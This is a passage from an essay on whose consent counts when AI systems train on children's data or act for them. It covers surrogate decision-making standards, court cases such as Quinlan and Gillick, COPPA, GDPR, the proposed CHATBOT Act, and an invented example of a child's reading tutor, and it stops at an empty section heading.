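# Whose Consent Counts When AI Systems Learn from Minors or Act for Them

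## How decisions are made for people who cannot consent

Surrogate decision-making means choosing on behalf of someone who cannot make a particular decision. The surrogate may be a parent, another relative, a guardian or a court. Doctors, judges and philosophers developed most of the rules for surrogates with hospital patients in mind: people in a coma, people with dementia or a severe intellectual disability, and children. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train AI systems on recordings, writing and pictures that children produce, and AI systems mark children's schoolwork, converse with them and carry out online tasks for them. Minors, who are people below the legal age of adulthood (usually 18), generally cannot give full legal consent to any of this, though some laws set lower ages for particular decisions.

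People who work on AI and minors disagree about whose agreement should count when a child cannot consent. Some would leave the decision to parents. Some would give real weight to the child's own agreement, and others would have whoever decides for the child work out what the child would want. Some hold that nobody's consent can permit certain uses, and some would let a body outside the family authorise some uses without asking families. All of them use the vocabulary of bioethics, the study of moral problems in medicine and research, so this section begins there.

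### Consent, permission, assent and dissent

Consent is a competent person's informed and voluntary authorisation of something in their own affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes one person as consenting to another's doing a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not consented to the same touch for another purpose.

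Valid consent requires information, understanding, voluntariness and competence. Much of the detail comes from *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics published by the US Department of Health and Human Services. Information covers the procedure, its purposes, its risks and expected benefits, any alternatives, and the offer to ask questions and to withdraw at any time. A person who receives all of this in a rush may understand very little of it, so investigators have to fit the explanation to the listener and sometimes have to test whether the listener understood. Voluntariness rules out coercion, which is an open threat of harm, and undue influence, such as an excessive reward. An otherwise acceptable inducement can also become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable, so a prize that would barely affect an adult's decision may unduly influence a child.

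Competence is the capacity to understand and make a decision, and it varies with the decision. Someone who cannot weigh up a complicated operation may still be able to settle everyday matters. Good teaching can improve what a child knows about a choice, but competence also requires maturity. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) observe in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* that young children may have well-considered wishes and may even give ethically valid consent to some procedures. But they may still lack the stable values and goals, and the ability to judge long-term benefits and risks, that harder decisions need.

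Many bioethicists call a parent's authorisation of something done to or with their child "parental permission" rather than "consent", because the parent is deciding for another person. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Consent by Proxy for Nonurgent Pediatric Care* (2017) follows this usage, with parents giving informed permission rather than informed consent. US research law uses the same term in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.402 Definitions* (1983). Consent makes an act acceptable because the person affected has agreed to it, whereas permission comes from someone else. The authority of permission therefore needs another basis, and people disagree about what that is.

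Assent is a child's own agreement after an explanation suited to their age, without the legal force of consent. US research regulations count only affirmative agreement as assent, not a mere failure to object. Dissent is the child's refusal or objection, so a nine-year-old who shrugs and carries on has given neither. Assent and dissent also differ in moral weight. The commission behind HHS's Belmont Report held that researchers should honour the objections even of people too immature to consent, unless the study offers a therapy unavailable elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent makes a similar point about the body, that a person's "no" often stands even when that person lacks the capacity for a valid "yes".

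*Informed Consent in Decision-Making in Pediatric Practice* (2016), a technical report for paediatricians, treats a child's part in decisions as growing with maturity. In England and Wales, a minor under 16 who understands enough (known as Gillick competence) may consent to treatment on their own.

### The usual order for adults

Bioethicists and lawyers mostly agree on the order of standards a surrogate should use when deciding for an adult who has lost competence. The surrogate begins with the advance directive, an instruction the person left while competent, which may name a surrogate or describe the treatment the person would accept or refuse. If no directive settles the matter, the surrogate uses substituted judgment and chooses what the person would have chosen if competent. If nobody knows enough about the person for that, the surrogate applies the best interests standard and chooses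 what is best for the person's welfare.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave the order its standard defence in *Deciding for Others* (1989). *Case and Commentary* (2009), a discussion in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, credits them with it and calls it highly influential. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, most legal statutes on the subject have adopted it. In his encyclopedia entry *Surrogate Decision-Making*, Brock restated the argument that informed consent serves self-determination and well-being, and that a surrogate should go on serving both when the patient cannot take part. Each later standard applies when the better evidence needed for the previous one is missing, so the standards do not compete.

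Advance directives rarely help a surrogate much. Most patients have none, and many directives contain phrases such as "no extraordinary measures", which leave the doctor and the family guessing. Surrogates therefore often have to rely on substituted judgment, which Brock considers useful mainly as a reminder of whose decision it is. A daughter deciding for her unconscious father has to set aside both what she would want in his place and what she wants for him, and try to work out what he would want. Several studies found that relatives often get this wrong. A surrogate falls back on best interests when there is no evidence of how the patient differs from anyone else, and the choice then usually comes down to what most reasonable people would pick.

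English law combines the standards in a single best interests test. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?*, an article on patients in a permanent vegetative state, treats the choice between the two standards as a false dichotomy for this reason. Most of the philosophical debate is about the American version, which applies the standards in a strict order.

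### Where substituted judgment came from

The legal idea is older than bioethics. In 1816 an English court allowed a gift from the estate of a mentally incompetent person to someone whom that person had no duty to support. The judges acted, as nearly as they could, on the motives that would have moved the owner. The doctrine dealt with the money of people who had once managed it themselves.

In 1969 a Kentucky court applied the doctrine to surgery, and two American cases in the 1970s extended it to the refusal of life-prolonging treatment. In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. Severe brain damage left her in a persistent vegetative state, breathing with the help of a respirator. Her doctors refused to withdraw it, so her father went to court for the authority to have it disconnected. The New Jersey Supreme Court decided *In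 Re Quinlan* in 1976. The judges reasoned that Karen would have a right to refuse the respirator if she were briefly lucid, and that she should not lose this right because she could not exercise it. They therefore let her guardian and family judge, as best they could, whether she would have exercised it.

Friends had testified about things Karen said before her injury, but the judges found that this testimony carried too little weight to show what she would choose. They relied in part on their belief that the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice for themselves or those closest to them. A famous early use of substituted judgment therefore relied partly on something close to a reasonable-person test. Mr Quinlan won as his adult daughter's guardian. The judges rejected the claim he made in his own right as a parent, but their reasoning matters for children because they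 noted that the cases recognising such a parental right had concerned the rearing of children.

In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), Massachusetts's highest court applied substituted judgment to a man with a mental age of about three. Joseph Saikewicz was 67, had lived in institutions for most of his life, and could not communicate in words. He developed leukaemia. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 50 per cent chance of a remission lasting two to thirteen months or more, but it had serious side effects, and a probate judge decided against it. The highest court agreed, reasoning that the right decision was the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, taking into account his present and future incompetence.

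That formula is strange, and the judges worked hard to apply it. Most competent patients accept chemotherapy, but they know why they are in pain, and hope makes it bearable. Saikewicz would have known only that strangers were hurting him and perhaps tying him down. The judges wrote that the fair comparison was with people told only that something outside their experience would be done to them, that it would hurt, and that they could not understand its advantages. This humane argument describes his situation well, but it is much weaker as an account of what he would have chosen, since he had never made a choice of this kind. Apart from what most patients do, everything the probate judge weighed concerned how treatment would affect him: his age, the side effects, the poor odds, the fear and the few extra months. A best interests judgment weighs the same things. The judges granted that in such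 a case they might have to rely more on objective criteria.

A Kentucky court had already blurred the two standards in the same way in *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), which the Massachusetts judges cite. It allowed surgeons to take a kidney from an incompetent man for a transplant. The court found that both he and the recipient would benefit, and presumed from the benefit that he would have agreed. When the only evidence of a person's choice is that the choice would be good for them, substituted judgment differs from best interests only in name.

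The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the usual explanation of why the substituted judgment standard can apply to formerly competent adults. A surrogate can reconstruct a choice from their past values and patterns of decision, and following that choice continues to respect their autonomy. A well-known difficulty arises when past wishes conflict with present interests. Brock describes a patient with dementia who once said that she would want no life-sustaining treatment in that condition. She no longer recognises her family but enjoys her days in front of the television, and she catches pneumonia. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser holds that the surrogate should go by her present interests, while the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave authority to the earlier, autonomous person. There is no consensus, but the patient in such cases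 did once have views of her own.

### Why the order does not carry over to a young child

Take a healthy nine-year-old and try to apply the order to her.

A child has no advance directive and could not have made one. A directive binds later surrogates because the person who gave it was competent at the time. A note from a child is good evidence of what she wants this week, and a decent surrogate would consider it, but it does not bind the surrogate because she was not competent when she wrote it.

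Substituted judgment also fails, and more information would not help. Her parents may know her tastes and fears better than relatives know those of any adult, but she has no settled intentions about matters of this kind. Sim and Wrigley (2026) argue in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* that the standard cannot apply as its proponents meant it to when a person below the age of competence has not yet formed such intentions.

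A surrogate who tries to decide as a nine-year-old would if she were competent has to imagine her changed, and it is unclear how much. If the imagined child keeps her own wants and gains only an adult's powers of reasoning, she is a person who has never existed, and nobody has evidence about what she would choose. If she gains an adult's wants as well, the surrogate must guess which adult she will become, and that depends partly on what adults decide for her now. The Saikewicz formula, which counts the incompetence itself among the facts to consider, works better for a man whose condition would never change than for a girl who will grow out of hers.

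The moral case for putting substituted judgment before welfare also does not apply to young children. It rests on respect for autonomy, since we would have had to follow the person's choices when they could make them, and so we now follow the closest approximation. A young child has not yet had autonomy over decisions like these, at least in the usual sense, so there is no autonomous choice to respect.

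A child's surrogate is also in a different position from an adult's. Brock's first reason for turning to an adult patient's close relative is that most patients would want that person to decide. This reason does not apply to a nine-year-old, who has not chosen her parents to decide for her. The remaining reasons, that her parents know her and care what happens to her, concern her welfare. Allen and colleagues add that parents decide from a second-person standpoint. They can observe and interpret a child's needs, but they lack the first-person knowledge that gives adult patients authority over their own care.

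Best interests is the only standard of the three that a surrogate can apply to a person who has never been competent, and Sim and Wrigley note that it does not require that the person ever will be. Surrogates in paediatrics therefore start with it instead of turning to it last. *A Tale of Two Capacities*, an article comparing children with vulnerable adults in research, describes it as the primary criterion for courts, doctors and parents, with parents having substantial discretion over what is best. Representatives of adults, by contrast, often have a legal duty to look first to the person's own wishes and values.

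The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on surrogates notes that a child who cannot make a complex medical decision may still have the "starting points" of one. She may love dancing or painting, or one treatment may keep her near a friend while another would not. A surrogate who ignored these things and chose what a generic reasonable person would choose would serve her interests badly, because on any sensible theory of welfare, part of what is good for someone is getting what she cares about. The best-interests standard, properly applied, can therefore look very similar to substituted judgment.

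The reply succeeds against a crude version of best interests that counts only pain and length of life, but it does not restore the order used for adults, for two reasons in the same entry. First, a child may value something that would wreck her other values without being able to see it, and then the surrogate should protect the others. Second, even a surrogate who follows her preferences closely is promoting her good and is not carrying out an autonomous decision, since she has made none. The reply does not apply to infants. A nine-year-old is in between, with plenty of starting points but few settled conclusions.

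The best-interests standard is hard to apply when the benefit goes to others. A sick child stands to gain from treatment, but she may gain nothing from nontherapeutic research, which seeks only general knowledge. A surrogate looking strictly to her welfare would struggle to agree to her taking part. International guidelines therefore limit the risk when a study offers no benefit to participants who cannot consent. Such a study may involve no more than minimal risk, meaning a risk no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations.

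The harm threshold lets outsiders override a parent only when the parent's choice risks serious harm to the child. Diekema, who advocates it, accepts the child's best interests as the guide for making the choice. According to *Harm is all you need?*, he wants the threshold used only to decide when to intervene against a refusal of treatment. Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, defend using best interests for that decision too.

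### Learning from a child, acting on a child, acting for a child

Doctors and judges made these standards for fairly clearly defined proposals, such as an operation or a drug trial. A proposal involving AI can be harder to define, because an AI system may learn from a child's data, act on the child, or act for the child. One product can do all three, and a company can ask for agreement to all of them with a single tick-box.

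AI systems learn through training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers on many examples so that it performs a task. In a model that turns speech into text, these numbers, often many millions of them, determine which words come out for a given sound. Engineers supply a recording of someone reading, along with the correct words, and a program measures the error in the model's output. The program then shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error and moves on to the next recording. After enough rounds, the model can transcribe voices that were not among the examples. The finished model does not store the recordings as files, and one child's voice usually changes the numbers very little. Still, the examples can leave traces in the model, and deleting the original recording does not remove them.

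An AI system acts on a child when it scores her, advises her or talks with her. Allen and colleagues imagine an 11-year-old, Emily, who needs spinal surgery and loves gymnastics. A hospital gives her a conversational system that explains the operation in words suited to her age, answers her questions about carrying her school bag, and helps her list questions for the surgeon. Allen and colleagues want a parent to authorise the system before a child under 16 uses it. They also worry about undue influence, because a program that patiently explains a decision to a child may also steer her choice.

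An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as booking, buying or filling in forms. Its principal is the person whose instructions and interests it should serve. The instructions and interests normally belong to the same person when an agent acts for a competent adult, but when it acts for a child, a parent may give instructions whose results affect the child.

In an invented example, Ana is nine and has trouble with reading. She practises with an AI reading tutor that listens to her read aloud, records her voice and corrects her mistakes. The company behind the tutor makes three requests.

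- **(a) Adapt the tutor to Ana.** The company would use her recordings to fit the tutor to her pronunciation and to choose texts at her level. The recordings would stay with the tutor, and the gain, if there is one, would go to her.
- **(b) Pass the recordings to a partner company.** The partner would use them, along with recordings from a great many other children, to train a general speech model for its own customers. Ana's lessons would carry on exactly as before whether or not her voice was included.
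- **(c) Let an agent book a speech assessment.** The tutor's records show that Ana stumbles over certain sounds. An AI agent with access to her records would find a clinic, make the appointment and answer the intake form, which has questions about her hearing, her early development and her family, and a box at the bottom for the signature of a parent or guardian.

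## The case for letting parents decide

The most familiar answer to the three requests about Ana is that the company should ask her parents. On this view, a company that honestly obtains a parent's permission may train on a young child's recordings or let an agent act for her without asking anyone else. Congress built American law on children's data around this idea, and several senators now want to extend it to teenagers who use chatbots.

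### Why parents and not someone else

Ana's parents know things that the tutor's records do not contain. Software can count how often she stumbles over a sound, but her parents know that her brother stumbled over the same sound until he was ten, that she speaks another language with her grandmother, and that she hates reading in front of strangers. Anyone applying the best interests standard needs facts like these, and in most families the parents know more of them than anyone else.

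Parents also live with the results. If the speech assessment leads to weekly therapy, they will drive their daughter there, pay for it or argue with the insurer, and cope when she refuses to go, while the company's product managers will never meet her. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents who placed their children in state mental hospitals, the US Supreme Court presumed that affection generally leads parents to act in their child's best interests. The justices knew that some parents do not, and saw this as a reason for caution but not for dropping the presumption.

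Ana's parents may be distracted or badly informed, but they ordinarily have the fewest conflicts of interest of anyone who could decide, because they gain nothing from the recordings whichever way they answer. The tutoring company and its partner both want the recordings. A school may be getting the software at a discount, and a government may be eager to have a domestic AI industry.

Finally, a free society lets families differ about how to raise children. In the 1920s Oregon voters passed a law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), writing that "the child is not the mere creature of the State". One family may be glad for Ana's voice to help other children who struggle with reading, while another thinks no company should keep a recording of a nine-year-old. A single official answer would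 overrule one of these families, though neither is being unreasonable.

The best-known defenders of parental authority in bioethics set limits on it. In *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision Making* (1998), the paediatrician and philosopher Lainie Friedman Ross defends what she calls constrained parental autonomy. On this view, parents need not always do what is best for a child and may weigh her interests against their own or a sibling's, so long as they meet her basic needs. This describes ordinary family life better than a strict best interests standard does, since parents can move house for a job or take one child to another's football match without wronging anyone. It also allows for nontherapeutic research, since parents may raise a child to take part in projects that help other people, provided the risk to her is low.

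The ethicist Lynn Gillam reaches a similar conclusion from hospital disputes. In *The zone of parental discretion* (2016), she describes an ethically protected space in which parents may make choices that are less than the best for their child. The zone ends where a choice would harm the child, so its limit is close to the harm threshold.

Gillam's boundary is harder to find when the decision concerns data. An oncologist can tell parents roughly what will happen if they refuse chemotherapy, but nobody can tell Ana's mother what a recording of her daughter's voice will make possible in 2040. Any harm will probably be small, late and hard to trace. Defenders of parental choice can reply that regulators cannot see that far ahead either, and that under uncertainty the people who care most about the child should decide. That is fair if parents have a real chance to refuse, which depends on the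 law and on how companies ask for consent.

### The American rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) dates from 1998, and its implementing rule took effect in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission (2025), the consumer protection agency that enforces both, amended the rule, and companies have had to comply with nearly all of the changes since 22 April 2026. The rule applies to websites and online services directed to children under 13, and to any other service with actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from them. A service that attracts children but does not target them as its main audience may first ask visitors their age, in a neutral way that does not encourage them to lie, and apply the rule's protections only to those who say they are under 13.

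Before such a service collects, uses or discloses a child's personal information, it must notify a parent and obtain verifiable parental consent. The law's term is "consent", though many bioethicists would call it permission. Parents may later review what the company collected, have it deleted and stop further use. The company may not require a child to disclose more information than is reasonably needed to take part in an activity.

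"Verifiable" is a modest standard. It requires a method reasonably calculated, given available technology, to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. A parent may use a credit or debit card if the account holder is notified of each transaction. The company may instead ask multiple-choice questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the household, or compare a photograph of the parent's face with an identity document and then promptly delete both. Each method gives some assurance that an adult is answering, but none proves that the adult is Ana's mother or brings in her father if the two disagree.

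The most important amendment for AI requires a company to get a parent's separate consent before it discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission considers a disclosure integral when it is necessary to provide what the customer is asking for. For a video game to work, for example, a platform may have to tell the game's publisher which purchases a child has made. Disclosures for money, for advertising, or to train or otherwise develop AI are not integral. The parent must agree to them by a distinct affirmative act, and must be able to refuse them while still letting the service itself collect and use the child's data. The agency has held since 1999 that a company may not shut a child out because her parent refused.

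As the rule is worded, the tutoring company does not need this second permission to train its own models on Ana's recordings. The separate requirement applies to disclosure to a third party, and a company that keeps the recordings and trains on them itself has not disclosed them. A contractor that only supports the service's internal operations does not count as a third party. The company still needs ordinary verifiable consent, which covers use as well as collection, so it must tell Ana's parents about the training before they agree. But one act of agreement can cover both the lessons and the company's own training, so a parent who dislikes the training may have to turn down the tutor altogether.

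This is an odd place to draw the line if the aim is to let parents decide. Ana's mother may care much more about what the recordings are used for than about which company holds them. Training a general product on her daughter's voice serves other customers, whether the tutoring company or its partner does the training. A legislator who wanted parents to decide would require separate consent in both cases.

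Parents also cannot decide if a company never asks them. In 2024 the US government sued TikTok, the video app, over children's privacy. According to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026), the government alleged that the company let children of 12 and under bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have restricted data collection. On 21 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement, one of the largest recoveries in any COPPA case. TikTok pays $300 million at once and the other $100 million when a court vacates an older consent decree against its predecessor, Musical.ly. No court determined liability, so the claims remain allegations. Even so, the case suggests that parental permission depends in practice on enforcement, and the government needed two years of litigation against one very large company to reach a settlement.

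### The European version

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives parents a role, but a narrower one. Under Article 8, when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, a child of 16 or over can consent alone. Below that age, a holder of parental responsibility must give or authorise consent, and the service must make reasonable efforts to check. Each country may set a lower age, down to 13. Germany kept 16 and Belgium chose 13, so a 14-year-old can consent alone in Belgium but not in Germany.

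Article 8 applies only where consent is the legal ground for using the data. European law also allows other grounds, such as a company's legitimate interests, which must be weighed against those of the person concerned, with particular care when that person is a child. A company that can rely on one of these grounds does not need a parent's agreement. American operators have some exceptions too, but for most uses of a young child's data they cannot avoid parental consent in this way.

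The regulation also limits parents in a way that COPPA does not. Its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, advise that a parent's consent should not be necessary for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child. A 12-year-old who writes to a helpline about her father should not have to get his permission first. People who agreed to data collection as children also have an express claim to have that data erased later, so a child may eventually revise her parent's decision.

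### Extending the veto to teenagers

COPPA covers children only until they turn 13, when most American children gain the same legal power over their data as adults. On 28 April 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the *CHATBOT Act* (S. 4407), which would change this for general-purpose AI chatbots. A child under 13 could use one only through a family account controlled by a parent. Before a teenager aged 13 to 17 could open an account, the company would have to notify a parent and obtain verifiable consent, which the parent could later revoke.

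Through a family account, a parent could limit the child's time on the chatbot, switch off notifications, rewards and financial transactions, and set how long the chatbot may draw on earlier conversations. The parent could also see a full record of the child's conversations and use tools to analyse it at scale. All settings would start at their most protective. If a parent agreed to a teenager's account but did not set up a family account, those settings would stay fixed.

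The bill's sponsors make the argument about motives. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* describes the bill's purpose as putting parents, not Big Tech, in charge of how children use chatbots. The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 5 August 2026, after replacing the April text with a substitute, so some of the details above may have changed. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz says the bill still includes family accounts, consent for teenagers and protective defaults. Companies would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, where a family account exists, notify the parents.

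The bill had not become law by the autumn. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the committee still had to negotiate with the House, which had passed its own package over the summer. According to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), lawmakers had not agreed on the competing online protection bills by 9 October. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

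Some critics of the CHATBOT Act defend parental authority themselves. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* to a one-size-fits-all mandate on how teenagers get access to AI. Casper (2026) reports in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* that a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon told the committee that parents should remain the main influence on their children's online habits, using tools they already have, and that federal mandates would replace their discretion. The association's members have a commercial interest in light rules, the kind of conflict that the case for parents warns about, but the point stands without them. Parents who trust their 16-year-old might want her to have an ordinary, private account. Under the April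 text, they could loosen the settings only by opening a family account, which would give them access to everything she writes. Even if they promised never to look, she would have no way to check.

Privacy is a stronger objection to parental control when the child is an older teenager. A girl of 16 may ask a chatbot about contraception, her doubts about the family's religion or whether she is gay, and she may do so because she cannot ask at home. The reasons for letting parents decide weaken as a child grows up, since a teenager increasingly knows things about herself that her parents do not. Those reasons also support controlling access more strongly than reading conversations, because a mother can judge whether her son should use a chatbot without reading what he writes to it.

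The objection is strongest in abusive homes. In the US government's annual *Child Maltreatment* reports, parents make up about three-quarters of perpetrators. An abused child may be writing about the same parent who can read the transcript. The suicide provision has the same problem, because a message to the parents could reach the person who caused the crisis. Cruz named no exception for this in his summary. Defenders can point out, as the justices did in *Parham*, that most parents are not abusers and that child protection law exists for those who are. That is a reason not to abolish parental permission, but it is a poor argument against a narrower exception, and Europe's treatment of counselling services shows that a legal system can make one.

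A third complaint is that the bill would lead companies to collect more data about everybody. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* treats age verification as a precondition for access under the bill. The April text would not require companies to verify ages or demand government identification. But it would make a company liable where a reasonable person would have known that a user was a minor, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend checking ages.

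On the same day, the committee approved a related bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would bar chatbots from keeping a minor's information for more than 30 days unless a parent agreed. Liu recounts that Cruz argued for letting parents choose a longer period, because a chatbot that remembers is more useful for learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that unlimited memory is risky for children. The committee kept both the limit and the parents' power to extend it, which is fairly close to Gillam's zone with a cautious default.

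### Whether parents read, understand and use controls

The case for letting parents decide assumes that they do decide, but evidence about adults in general gives reason to doubt that many do. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. The privacy policy went unread by 74 per cent, and 98 per cent did not notice that the terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Most of these students were probably not parents, and nobody thought the demand was enforceable, but the experiment is a fair test of whether people read what they agree to. In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Joseph Turow and colleagues tested understanding with 17 true-or-false questions about commercial data practices. Of roughly 2,000 American adults,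 77 per cent got nine or fewer right, little better than guessing.

Defenders reply that adults keep the right to accept terms for themselves even when they fail to read them, though a parent who skips the notice puts someone else at risk. Their stronger argument is that companies ask for consent in the wrong way. A long notice at sign-up gets little attention, whereas a short question about one use might get a real answer. The Federal Trade Commission accepted part of this argument when it required companies to get parents' separate agreement for disclosures to third parties. After some commenters warned of consent fatigue, the agency let companies ask either at sign-up or when the child reaches a feature that involves sharing the data. It also prohibited designs that mislead or manipulate parents. Researchers can now test whether parents understand the new question better than the old notice.

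Even verification deters parents. A programme that certifies companies' compliance told the agency that parents offered the card method use it at most 11 per cent of the time, and only when they know the charge will be refunded. The agency has since dropped the charge requirement.

Parents who want to allow something often do so even when the rules forbid it. In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai, Jason Schultz and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook barred children under 13, as many services did to avoid having to comply with COPPA, so a law meant to give parents control had led companies to remove the choice. Yet 55 per cent of the parents of 12-year-olds said that their child had an account, and about three-quarters of those parents had helped to create it. These parents may have been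 careless, or they may have been making the kind of decision that this view assigns to them and having to lie to carry it out. The researchers leaned towards the second reading.

Uptake of parental controls is low. The Pew Research Center's *Parents, Teens and Digital Monitoring* (2016) surveyed 1,060 parents of American teenagers in 2014 and 2015. It found that 39 per cent had used parental controls to block, filter or monitor what their teenager did online, while 61 per cent had checked which websites the teenager visited. Uptake on Snapchat was much lower. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of the company behind Snapchat, told a Senate committee that its supervision tool linked about 400,000 teenagers' accounts to a parent's, or about 2 per cent of its roughly 20 million American teenage users.

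It is also unclear whether parental controls help. Arup Kumar Ghosh, Karla Badillo-Urquiola, Mary Beth Rosson and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers for *A Matter of Control or Safety?* (2018). Teenagers whose parents used control apps reported more online risks, including harassment and sexual solicitation. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show that the apps caused any of this, and some parents may have installed them after something went wrong. But it doesn't support the assumption that more monitoring makes children safer.

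A defender can say that most parents supervise by talking to their children, and the Pew survey found that nearly all of them do talk about what is appropriate online. A defender can also say that protective defaults help families who never open the settings page, which is why the CHATBOT Act has them. I think this is a good argument for protective defaults but a weaker one for parental authority. If most parents leave the settings alone, the senators and engineers who choose the defaults have made most of the decisions, and parents mainly have a right to change them.

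### Parents who publish their children

Some parents do have a stake in their child's data. The Children's Commissioner for England, in *Who Knows What About Me?* (2018), estimated that parents post an average of 1,300 photographs and videos of a child by the time she is 13. Most do it to please grandparents, but some make a living from channels that star their child, and they have the same sort of interest in her image that the tutoring company has in Ana's voice.

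COPPA does not cover these pictures, because it governs personal information that online services collect from children, and the pictures come from adults. Companies have since scraped such family photographs for AI training without asking the parent or the child. A defender of parental choice should concede that not all of this is within a parent's discretion. A consistent follower of Ross would accept a family channel, like other trade-offs within the family, as long as the child's basic needs are secure, and would look for protection where the parent's interest competes with the child's. Illinois took that approach in 2024, when it began requiring parents who earn money from videos of a child to set some of it aside for the child. Ordinary oversharing is a weaker objection. It shows that parents misjudge risks that almost no one understood when the pictures were posted, but not that a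 company or an agency would have judged them better.

### The verdict on Ana

Request (a), to adapt the tutor to Ana, is the easy one. Her parents can weigh a benefit to her against a modest risk, and their permission is enough. COPPA requires only ordinary verifiable consent. The company should not treat that permission as covering the training of its general products, even where the law would let it put both into one notice, because it would not have clearly asked Ana's parents about that use.

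Request (b), to pass her recordings to the partner, needs its own permission, which the law also requires. Under both Ross's and Gillam's accounts, the parents may agree or refuse, provided that the risk to Ana is low. If they refuse, her lessons must carry on as before. The problem with their agreeing is that they will know the partner's name, or perhaps only its category, but have little idea who might receive the recordings after that. If they ask for the files to be deleted after the partner has trained on them, it will be too late to undo the training.

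Under this view, the agent may search for clinics and suggest times for request (c), but a parent must approve the appointment. The agent's principal is therefore the parent, acting for Ana. Sending her records to the clinic is arguably integral under COPPA if her parents asked for the booking, but this is much harder to defend if the agent started the process unprompted. Her parents, unlike the tutor, know the answers to the intake form's questions, so they should fill in or check the form, and one of them should sign it. A general permission they ticked months earlier, when they only wanted help with her reading, should not count as that signature.

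## The case for the child's own agreement

Ana's parents could approve all three requests without Ana hearing about any of them. Some people think this would wrong her even if her parents chose well. They hold that a child's yes or no has moral weight of its own, very little in a toddler and more each year, until at some point before 18 it can settle the matter. They can accept that parents usually know best and still think Ana should be asked, because the recordings are of her voice and she is the one who will go to the clinic.

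### Evolving capacities

The main legal source for this view is the United Nations' 1989 *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which every UN member state except the United States has ratified. Article 5 obliges governments to respect the right and duty of parents to give a child "appropriate direction and guidance" in exercising her rights, in a way that fits her evolving capacities. The rights belong to the child, and her parents help her use them. *Article 5 parental guidance and child's evolving capacities*, an explanation by the children's rights organisation CRIN, concludes that children should exercise their rights themselves as they become competent.

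Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, as published by the Children's Commissioner for Wales, gives every child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her. Adults must give those views "due weight" according to her age and maturity.

Neither article gives the child the final decision. The weight due to a child's views might be almost nothing at four and almost total at seventeen, and the articles do not set it for the ages in between. Varadan (2019), in *The Principle of Evolving Capacities under the UN Convention*, observes that the idea of a child exercising her rights independently is still not fully accepted in international law. The duties also fall on governments, so a company that wants Ana's recordings has to ask her only if a national law requires it.

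### What Gillick grants

Four years before the Convention, English judges had gone further. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. She won in the Court of Appeal but lost in the House of Lords by three votes to two (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985).

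Lord Fraser thought it verged on the absurd to say that a 15-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. He held that parents' rights exist for the child's benefit, and only so far as they help parents do their duty. He adopted an earlier judge's description of parental custody as a "dwindling right" that starts as control and ends as little more than advice. Under Lord Scarman's test, which doctors still use, the child must have enough understanding and intelligence to "understand fully what is proposed".

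The judgment grants less than its reputation suggests. Before prescribing, Lord Fraser's doctor had to satisfy himself on five matters:

- the girl would understand his advice;
- he could not persuade her to tell her parents or let him tell them;
- she was very likely to have sex with or without contraception;
- her physical or mental health would probably suffer without it;
- her best interests required him to go ahead without her parents' consent.

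Only the first condition concerns the girl's competence. A girl who met all five could agree to something a doctor had already judged good for her. Cave (2014), in *Goodbye Gillick*, argues more generally that competence lets minors authorise only decisions that the relevant adults think are in their best interests.

### Why a yes counts for more than a no

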